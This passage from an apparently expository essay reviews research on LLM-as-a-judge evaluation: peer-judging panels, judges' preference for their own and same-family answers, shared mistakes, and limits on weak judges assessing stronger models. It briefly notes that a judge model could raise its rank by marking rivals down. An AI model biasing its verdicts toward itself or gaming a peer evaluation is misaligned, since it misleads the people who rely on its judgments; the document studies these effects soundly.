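*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 66 models. The judges compared pairs of answers instead of giving marks, and no model voted on a comparison that included its own answer.

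The method adds models to the ranking one at a time, because having every model judge every pair would take too many judgments. It first ranks six models in full. Each new model is then compared with the one in the middle of the list, and the other models vote on which answered better. If the new model wins, it is compared with the middle of the upper half, and if it loses, with the middle of the lower half. Each step halves the range, so about six comparisons are enough to place a model roughly among 66. Comparisons with its closest neighbours then settle its exact position. On the MT-Bench questions, this reduced the number of judgments from about 2.2 million to 520,000, and the ranking matched human votes just as well. The method also gives higher-ranked models more weight as judges, but removing the weights lowered the correlation with human votes on these questions only from 0.957 to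 0.949.

The overall ranking, which also covers mathematics, reasoning and science, had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. This is an impressive result, but the models ranged from OpenAI's o1-preview to Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Extending the tier example shows that such a high correlation is little evidence that close pairs are in the right order. Suppose a panel sorted 66 models correctly into 11 groups of six but reversed the order within every group. Its Spearman correlation would be 0.984, higher than the one Yin and colleagues reported. In their data, neighbouring models each won about half of their comparisons with one another, so their exact order means little.

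On the MT-Bench questions, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.956 for the full panel, 0.938 for Qwen2-70B alone, 0.930 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.815 for Llama-3-70B. The panel was only slightly better than the best single judge but much better than the worst. A panel is still useful, because an evaluator may not know in advance which judge is worst.

Llama's preference for itself and its model family seems to explain much of its poor result. In a list of 15 models, it ranked itself first and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, second, ahead of o1-mini and o1-preview. The panel ranked the two Llama models ninth and fourth, respectively.

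The panel's own list also placed Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, just above Llama-3-70B, even though Llama is some 35 times larger. On physics questions, the panel gave Gemma 25 points and Llama 75. Gemma may have been good at everyday requests, or most judges may have liked the style of its answers, and adding more judges would not show which explanation is right.

The method for choosing questions could make this problem worse. Yin and colleagues kept the questions whose rankings of the models agreed best with the average ranking over all questions. This removes badly written questions that produce random results, and the chosen questions matched human votes better than a random selection. However, if only the best models answered a hard question correctly and most judges failed to notice, that question would produce an unusual ranking, and the method would tend to discard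 it even though it best separates the strongest models.

### Gemini 3 Pro in third place

On AutoBench, a public leaderboard, models write the questions, answer them and mark the answers from 1 to 5. In its fourth run, AutoBench (2025) ranked 33 models using 21 of them as judges. GPT-5.1 came first with 4.49, GPT-5 second and Gemini 3 Pro third with 4.39, although Gemini led on many academic benchmarks. As in the tier example, the overall correlation was high even though results differed for the leading models. Across all models, AutoBench's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

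AutoBench's explanation is that weaker judges miss the subtler merits of stronger models' answers. To save money, the project had left the most expensive models off the panel, which ranged from small models such as Phi-4 to mid-range ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. When AutoBench removed the weakest judges, the top models' scores moved slightly closer to their scores on other benchmarks. But it doubts that better judges would fully close the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

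If Gemini's answers were better and a judge couldn't see why, the judge should rate the two models about equally. If 14 of the 21 judges saw no difference and the other seven gave Gemini 0.3 points more, Gemini would still lead by 0.1 points on average. For Gemini to fall behind, some judges must have preferred GPT-5.1 for another reason. They may have liked its longer answers, as Karpathy's panel perhaps did. GPT-5.1 may also have been better at the questions AutoBench's models write, which differ from those in academic exams.

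The marks were also very close. Gemini 3 Pro was only 0.02 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, a far cheaper model. In mathematics, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.31, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 4.30 and GPT-5.1 with 4.29. Differences of a hundredth of a point are too small to show which model is better at mathematics.

An experiment with smaller models offers stronger evidence that weak judges overlook mistakes. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 12 openly available models with 40 questions. The models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, ranged from 8% to 73%, but their AutoBench scores only ranged from 3.58 to 4.17. The instructions allowed at most 2 points for an answer with any factual error. The model with 8% accuracy probably made many errors, yet no model averaged below 3.58. Some of the questions may have been easy, since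 small models wrote them, but the judges probably did not apply the rule properly.

In the mathematics category, gpt-oss-20b ranked eighth of the 12 models, behind a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Yet it was by far the most accurate of the group on the science test GPQA, with 71.5%. The 40 questions were spread over ten topics, so the mathematics score is probably based on about four questions, and chance may explain some of the low ranking.

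The panel still did better than a single judge. The Spearman correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.78 for the panel and 0.61 when gpt-oss-20b marked all the answers alone. With GPQA, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. This is surprising if weak judges are the main problem, because gpt-oss-20b was the strongest of the 12 models. With only 12 models and 40 questions, though, neither difference is reliable.

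AutoBench is supposed to reduce the influence of weak judges by giving each one a weight in proportion to its own score:

weight of judge *j* = score of *j* / sum of all scores

But the scores are so close that the weights are almost equal. In the experiment by Loi and colleagues, the final scores give gpt-oss-20b 9.0% of the total weight and the lowest-scoring model 7.8%, while an equal share would be 8.3%. Judges that fail to tell good answers from bad ones therefore also prevent the weighting from working. An evaluator could avoid this by basing the weights on a test with known answers.

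### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A simple model of a judge's mark helps to explain these results:

mark = *q* + *t* + *g* + noise

Here *q* is the quality of the contestant's answers, and *g* is how generous the judge is. The judges' shared taste, *t*, is the extra points a typical judge gives the contestant's style for reasons unrelated to quality. A judge may also add a bonus when it marks its own answer.

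Peer scores exclude a model's marks for itself, so they leave out that bonus. Generosity nearly cancels out because almost the same judges mark every contestant, and the noise shrinks as the number of marks grows. This leaves *q* + *t*, and averaging cannot separate the two.

Suppose model A has a quality of 7.0 and model B has 7.3, but the typical judge gives A an extra 0.5 points for its style. A's expected score is then 7.5, which puts it ahead of B. If the difference between their marks in a single comparison has a standard deviation of 2 points, A comes out ahead about 54% of the time with one mark each, since Φ(0.2/2) ≈ 0.54. With 400 independent marks each, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.1, and A comes out ahead about 98% of the time. The extra marks make the panel more consistent but also more likely to choose the worse model.

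Differences in how generously judges mark don't completely cancel out in peer scores, because no judge's score includes its own mark. If one of 12 judges marks every rival a point too low, each rival's peer score falls by 1/11, or about 0.09 points, while the strict judge's own score stays the same. A model can therefore still improve its rank by marking down its competitors, even when self-votes are excluded. Rescaling each judge's marks to the same average and spread removes this advantage, and in *Agents-as-Peers* doing so barely changed the ranking.

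Some family preference also remains in the panel's scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had two models on that panel, so six of the 12 received marks from another model from the same company. If that model added a full point, the peer score would rise by 0.09. That is too little to matter between tiers, but it could easily decide the order of two close models.

Combining rankings instead of marks has similar limits. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models rank all six models' anonymous answers. They combined the six rankings for each question using several voting methods and compared the results with the models' order on Chatbot Arena. The best method, Kemeny–Young, chooses the order that contradicts the judges' rankings on the fewest pairs. Its average per-question Pearson correlation with the Arena order was 0.367,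 compared with 0.313 for the best single judge. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the model with the fewest first places, gave −0.151 from the same rankings. Some of the low correlation is unavoidable because the best model overall doesn't write the best answer to every question. The match with human votes was closest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing, where taste matters more.

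A panel can cancel out some of its judges' preferences if the judges disagree. The five judges in *Judging the Judges* were divided over padding, so their average padding score was only 0.18, less than half of the highest individual score. But they all favoured markdown, and their average markdown score was 0.53, higher than two of the judges' own scores. Judges also share errors, so the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

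## Judging a model as strong as the judge or stronger

Judges are most likely to share an error on questions that none of them can answer. Evaluators face such questions whenever a new model may be better than every model available to judge it. A judge is useful in that situation only if it can recognise abilities it doesn't have.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested whether models judge better on questions they can answer. Three fairly weak models answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. Eleven judges, most of them stronger, then answered the same questions and separately marked each of the three models' answers as correct or incorrect.

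The researchers measured the verdicts with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a judge on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on questions it couldn't. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scores were 91% and 35%. All 11 judges scored higher on the questions they could answer.

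Much of this gap is misleading. A judge that accepts every answer gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 ≈ 89% if 80% of the answers are correct, but only 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 ≈ 33% if 20% are. Questions that the judge can answer are usually easier, so the weaker models get more of them right too, and a judge that accepted everything would show a large gap without using any knowledge. The real judges also tended to accept too many answers. On average, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

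Lin and colleagues therefore adjusted for whether the contestant's answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, the remaining correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and judging the contestant's answer correctly was between 0.13 and 0.29. They call this weak, but correlations between two yes-or-no outcomes are often small even when the effect matters. Suppose a judge can answer half of the questions, and its verdicts are right 85% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the rest. The correlation is only 0.23, despite the difference of 20 percentage points.

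Giving the judge its own answer to compare with the contestant's strengthened the link. On MMLU-Pro, it also improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. But this method is risky when the contestant is the stronger model, because the judge may reject a correct answer that differs from its own wrong one.

### Errors the judge could not fix

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured the effect of a judge's own ability more directly. It used OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult questions, many of them about programming, mathematics or logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, using a different type of error for each version. One type removed a crucial detail. For example, a command meant to delete a database's inactive users would instead delete every user.

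Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers, once without help and once with feedback explaining how to correct the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also received the feedback, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. Its verdicts on a sample of these revisions closely matched those of human annotators.

In 574 cases, Qwen fixed the error only with feedback, which produced pairs of revisions where the better one was known. Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs and chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

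The errors that Gemini could not fix may be harder for any judge to notice, so the gap does not prove that its inability to fix them caused the worse verdicts. Either way, a judge is less reliable on problems beyond its ability. But 72.2% is still much better than guessing, so Gemini could often recognise a correction that it had failed to make itself.

It helped to use a judge much stronger than the contestant. On pairs of Qwen's revisions, Qwen itself chose the corrected one in 67.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no advantage over Gemini 3 Flash on 205 pairs of Flash's revisions, in which again only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in just 54.6% of cases and Flash in 54.4%.

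Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain those last results. When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the faulty version in 97–99% of cases. Even if all its failures had involved those 205 errors, it would still have recognised at least three-quarters of them. The revisions also differed in other ways, and style changes made up a larger share of the edits in those made without feedback. The judge apparently gave these changes too much weight.

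### Shared mistakes

A judge that gets a question wrong may also accept another model's answer with the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues had to separate this effect from self-preference. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes and whether judges give higher marks to models that share theirs.

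Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The researchers' measure, CAPA, therefore removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that both models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach.

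Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They would choose the same wrong option on another 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. A similarity of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models.

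Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge using multiple-choice answers to the same 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the difference in marks is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But adjusting for accuracy still left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, which was significant for every judge.

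Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from its own family, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. This apparent family preference may come partly from shared mistakes, since models from one maker probably learn some of the same errors.

Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys might explain some of this, because strong models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, and it shows only a correlation. If the trend has continued, though, a panel of today's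 best models may judge less independently than its size suggests.

### When the better model gets the lower mark

Shared mistakes can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge can correctly answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and it marks contestants by comparing their answers with its own. All the contestants are right wherever the judge is right, and they also get some of the judge's other 20 questions right:

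| Contestant | Correct answers | Mistakes shared with the judge | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The judge accepts A's ten wrong answers because it made the same mistakes, and it rejects C's correct answers to the 20 questions it got wrong itself. As a result, it ranks the best contestant last and the worst first.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens under these conditions. Real contestants don't get every question right that the judge does, and many questions have more than two possible answers, so the effect is usually weaker. But when the researchers used the answers of Llama-3-70B in place of the MMLU answer key, the order of the top ten models changed considerably, although 79% of Llama's answers were correct. (A milder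 form of this effect may help to explain why Gemini 3 Pro came only third on AutoBench despite leading on most academic benchmarks.)

A judge can mark most answers correctly and still rank models in the wrong order. If it marks 95% of answers correctly, its mistakes could make one model look 5 percentage points better than it is and another 5 points worse. Without further information, an evaluator could trust the judge's ranking only for models more than 10 points apart. To rank models 2 points apart reliably, the judge would have to mark more than 99% of answers correctly.

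### Correcting the marks with a few true labels

Evaluators can measure a judge's bias and subtract it. They need a small random sample of answers that have both a judge's mark and a true label, for example from an expert, and a much larger set that has only the judge's marks. The method, prediction-powered inference, then calculates

estimated score = average judge mark on the large set + average of (true label − judge mark) on the small set

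Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. Experts check the model's answers to another 500 questions and find that 74% are correct, while the judge accepted 81% of the same answers. The judge's acceptance rate was 7 points too high on this sample, so the model's estimated score is 80% − 7 = 73%. The evaluator has to repeat the correction for each model, because the judge may overrate one and underrate another.

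The corrected estimate has no systematic bias, but it still has random error, because the 500 checked answers may not be typical. If the judge's marks say little about the truth, the correction can even make the estimate less precise than the experts' 74% alone. A refined version therefore takes a weighted average:

final estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × average true label

The more closely the judge's marks follow the true labels, the higher λ should be. With the best value of λ, the result is never less precise than one based on the true labels alone.

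The gain in precision depends on ρ, the Pearson correlation between the judge's marks and the true labels across the contestant's answers. With *n* true labels, the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single label. An unlimited supply of judge marks can remove at most a share ρ² of that variance, which leaves σ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. The labels therefore do the work of at most

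*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 labels do the work of 1,000 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1,333. That figure assumes unlimited judge marks. With 10,000 of them, the same formula adjusted for the smaller supply gives about 1,294, so buying more marks would add very little.

### Why the judge can at best double the labels

The main result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* puts a ceiling on this gain when the judge is no better than the contestant. The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the answers with true labels are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and uses only the marks and labels, not the content of the questions. The judge's marks must also agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the contestant answers correctly:

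0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ contestant's score

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. An evaluator still needs at least half as many true labels as without the judge, however many marks the judge provides.

For example, suppose a contestant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's marks match the truth on 90 of the 100. The most useful judge with this agreement rate would reject all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so only half the answers it rejects would be wrong. The correlation between its marks and the truth would be 0.67, and 1,000 true labels combined with its marks would give as precise an estimate as 1,800 true labels alone. If the judge instead rejects 5 correct answers and accepts 5 wrong ones, agreement is still 90%, but the correlation falls to 0.44 and the 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about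 1,250.

Even a useless judge can agree with the truth most of the time. A judge that rejects one answer in ten at random would agree with the truth on 82% of this contestant's answers and get the average score right. But its marks would contain no information about which answers were wrong, so they would not reduce the number of labels needed.

The maximum gain is larger when the judge is better than the contestant, rising from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes. But in tests on MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below 2 in almost every case, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. The exception was Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker than its judges. Dorner and colleagues also let Llama-3.1-405B give a probability that an answer was correct instead of a yes or no. This increased the gains, but they remained below 2 for contestants about as good as the judge or better.

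Halving the number of expert labels can still save a lot of money, but evaluators who want a cheap judge to replace the experts hope for a much larger reduction.

The theorem does not cover methods that accept a small bias in exchange for less random error, such as the one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). This method estimates how often the judge catches a bad answer and how often it wrongly flags a good one, and uses the labelled answers to rule out implausible values for both rates. Compared with other methods, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 1.4 times as many labels. But in the main experiments the judge was at least ten times the size of the contestant, so these results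 don't show how well the method works when the contestant is stronger.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The limit also doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes many attempts, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. Completed puzzles and programs that come with good tests are also easy to check. On these tasks, a judge can judge a stronger model's work if it carries out the check, but it may not. In the bookshop example from MT-Bench, GPT-4 accepted a wrong total even though it could find the right one on its own.

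Checking the answer to a factual question is often no easier than answering it. A judge that doesn't know the right dose of a drug can't tell whether an answer is correct unless it can look the dose up. On a yes-or-no question, deciding whether someone else's answer is right is the same task as answering the question.

The task becomes easier again if the judge receives the right answer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), models predicted how a software environment would respond to an agent's actions, and three judges compared the predictions with the real responses. GPT-5.2 was much stricter than Gemini 3 Flash, but the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. When an evaluator already has the right answers, the judge only has to compare them with what the models wrote, which leaves less room for its own mistakes.

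### JudgeBench and the judge's own level

*JudgeBench* pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Judges must pick the correct one without an answer key. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that checking an answer is not always much easier than solving the problem.

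By 2026 scores were much higher. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists 84.2% for DeepSeek-V3 in January on its page *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*. Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The set-ups differed, so small gaps between these scores mean little, but the best judges have come close to solving the benchmark.

That does not show that they can now judge models stronger than themselves. The questions were hard for GPT-4o, but a leading model of 2026 can probably answer most of them, so its score mainly reflects how well it judges work below its own level. The 96% is good evidence for using such a judge on weaker models, but little evidence of how well it judges its equals.

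Judges seem to do well on JudgeBench partly by working out the answer themselves. Wizwand lists 83.9% for a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length and 74% for the ordinary version. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) limited two other Qwen3 models to 64 tokens per reply, too few to reason in. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.1% and the 32-billion-parameter model 61.5%. Under the same limit on RewardBench, an easier set of answer pairs, the smaller model scored 78% and the larger one 87%. Extra size apparently helped when a judge could assess the answers at a glance, but not when it had to solve the problem.

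A specialised judge can do better than a general one of the same size. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, trained only to score answers, reached 76.4%. Dorner and colleagues mention training such a judge as another way around their limit, where enough data exists.

### Research reports with one planted error

Long pieces of work are harder to check. *AgentJudgeBench* tested judges on 3,808 tasks in which a model had to use software tools in several steps that depended on one another. On the hard tasks, every judge, whatever its size, levelled off at 77–82% accuracy when it wasn't shown the true answer.

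Research agents, which search for information in many steps and then write a report with sources, are harder still to judge. For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took real runs and reports by such agents and had a model insert one error into each. In the resulting pairs of original and altered versions, the error was in the reasoning in 140 pairs, in tool use in 132 and in the final report in 200. Two people checked that the altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not.

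Each of 14 judges scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. gpt-oss-120b had the highest success rate for reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). Despite scoring 96% on JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 24.1% of cases for reasoning errors, 28.0% for tool use and 32.5% for reports.

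Equal scores counted as failures, so these figures do not mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning errors. A judge that guessed without ties would have been right about half the time, so Qwen must have given the two versions the same score in most cases. A judge may also notice a small flaw in a long report and reasonably decide that it isn't worth a lower mark. The test therefore shows that the scores were too coarse to register a single error, but not that the judges could not see it.

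Detection rates also varied with the kind of error. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of structural errors in tool use, but only 37% of steps that lacked proper support in the evidence. The 91% is based on only about 11 errors. To find unsupported steps, a judge has to compare what the agent did with what its sources contained, which means repeating part of the research.

Judging individual steps instead of the whole run raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some errors, such as a report drifting from the question, show only in the context of the whole run, and judges found these more easily when they read everything at once.

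## Benchmarks in which one company's model marks its rivals

When a benchmark relies on a single judge, that judge's mistakes and preferences directly affect the published ranking. The judge often comes from a company whose own models are in the ranking. One example is OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). For each answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met.

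Every criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or wrong content. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 7 and 5 points, misses one worth 8, and contains a mistake worth −4. Its score is (7 + 5 − 4)/20 = 40%. If the judge overlooks the mistake, the score rises to 60%.

OpenAI has good reasons to use a model as the judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI summaries, which required 41,180 verdicts. The researchers had no clinical training and could not have checked that many by hand, so they used GPT-4.1 too. A fixed judge also applies the same standard to models released months apart.

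GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites OpenAI's own check on 60,896 examples, where GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of seven themes. On 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts, *Does the Citation Matter?* found a macro-F1 score of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 among physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

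That evidence supports GPT-4.1 as a judge in general, but it can't rule out vendor bias, because most of GPT-4.1's mistakes could still favour OpenAI's models. This is worth checking because Ansari and colleagues found that an OpenAI judge rated its own medical answers much higher than other judges did.

Another company's judge would not necessarily be better. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted invented facts into answers and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 mark both versions. In most pairs, each model failed to give the altered answer a lower score. Any judge that marks from a list of criteria can only penalise errors that the list's writers anticipated.

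### Do yes-or-no criteria remove self-preference?

A yes-or-no question gives a judge less freedom than a mark out of ten, so the judge might show less self-preference. To test this, Pombal and colleagues had 12 models from five families answer the same tasks and judge all the answers. They started with two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions such as "no commas". They also took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and asked the judges whether each model's code would pass each test.

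Their measure covers only the criteria that an answer failed:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table's last column shows by how many points each judge raised or lowered its own HealthBench score, relative to how it scored the other models.

| Judge | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench | Shift in its own HealthBench score |
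|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |

Most of the IFEval ratios are too uncertain to interpret. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Its LiveCodeBench ratio of 20 is clearly above 1, but GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly. It rarely passed other models' broken code, so even a moderate error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. If it passed 1% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 would mean it passed about 20% of its own.

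Strong models' bugs may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but gpt-oss-120b's fell to 1.1, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent self-preference. Grouping by difficulty doesn't account for blind spots specific to one model, which might also lead GPT-5 to miss the same bug in a rival's code.

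HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of a panel of five models, one from each family. They then measured how far each judge differed from the panel on average and subtracted that difference, to remove general leniency or strictness. Only seven of the 12 judges raised their own scores, and most of the shifts were small, though the researchers describe the pattern as clear.

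GPT-5's 4.6 points would not have changed the winner. The panel gave GPT-5 71.2 and the runner-up, gpt-oss-120b, 63.0. With GPT-5 as the only judge, that lead would have grown from about 8 points to 14. But four other models were within 3.4 points of one another, so a 4.6-point shift could have moved any of them past the other three. Using Gemma 3 4B as the only judge would have distorted the ranking far more. The panel scored this small model 23.5 points below GPT-5, while Gemma scored the two practically level.

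None of this measures the error in OpenAI's published scores, because Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1. The two OpenAI judges they did test slightly lowered each other's scores. The panel could also be wrong, since GPT-5 matched physicians' verdicts as well as two of the panel's members, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, did.

Yes-or-no criteria seem to reduce self-preference, which was much stronger on IFEval when judges compared two answers directly. The wording and topic of the criteria also matter. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points, and stronger for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

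### A comparison of conduct, marked by Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models from five companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It measured whether a model treats opposing political views alike, which is a matter of conduct rather than intelligence, but it is relevant here because Anthropic also tried other judges.

Each model received 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude, the judge, checked whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude did not rank its maker's models first, but the company still got favourable coverage from Fortune (2025), which reported that the results suggested Claude Sonnet 4.5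 did as well as or better than its competitors.

Anthropic then had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 mark a sample of the replies. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Anthropic cites this consistency as one reason to use a model as the judge. Sonnet's even-handedness scores for the contestants correlated with Opus's at more than 0.99 and with GPT-5's at 0.86. Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the judge.

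The correlation of 0.86 is weaker support than it seems, because Llama scored so far below the other five models. A second judge could give Llama 75% and exactly reverse the order of the others, with 97% for GPT-5, 96% for Sonnet, 95% for Opus, 94% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, and the correlation would still be 0.86. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 did this, but the correlation alone doesn't rule it out.

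According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, switching the judge changed Llama's score the most. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a much better argument. Claude rejected such pairs, which seems closer to the stated criteria, so this disagreement is not good evidence of vendor bias. Part of the gap may also be technical, because Anthropic could read the probabilities behind Claude's verdicts but not those behind GPT-5's. That access is another practical reason for a company to use its own model as the judge.

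A second judge can't correct for the design of the test. Anthropic defined even-handedness and trains Claude to meet that definition. It tested Claude with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic disclosed these choices and published its prompts and data, so other researchers can rerun the test with different choices.

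### Marks for the rest of the family

HealthBench's judge is older than the models OpenAI now wants to test, so family preference matters more there than self-preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured both with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer on the same scales. The researchers fitted this model, simplified here:

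judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *γ* × own answer + *λ* × same family

"Own answer" and "same family" are each 1 or 0, and "same family" is 1 only for other models in the judge's family. The constant *a* accounts for a judge's leniency, and *b* for a judge that responds more or less strongly to quality than people do. *γ* then measures self-preference, and *λ* measures family preference.

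GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the scores of the models being judged. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the bias.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human ratings could inflate these estimates. If people overlook some of the real difference between a good answer and a poor one, the regression may treat a strong model's deserved marks as favouritism. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from models in other families.

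In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) kept the contestant the same and changed the judge, a method that doesn't need human ratings. No model judged its own answers. Qwen's models received 62.0% of the available support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing Qwen judges' support for their own family with their support for other families would have given a misleading 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also the best.

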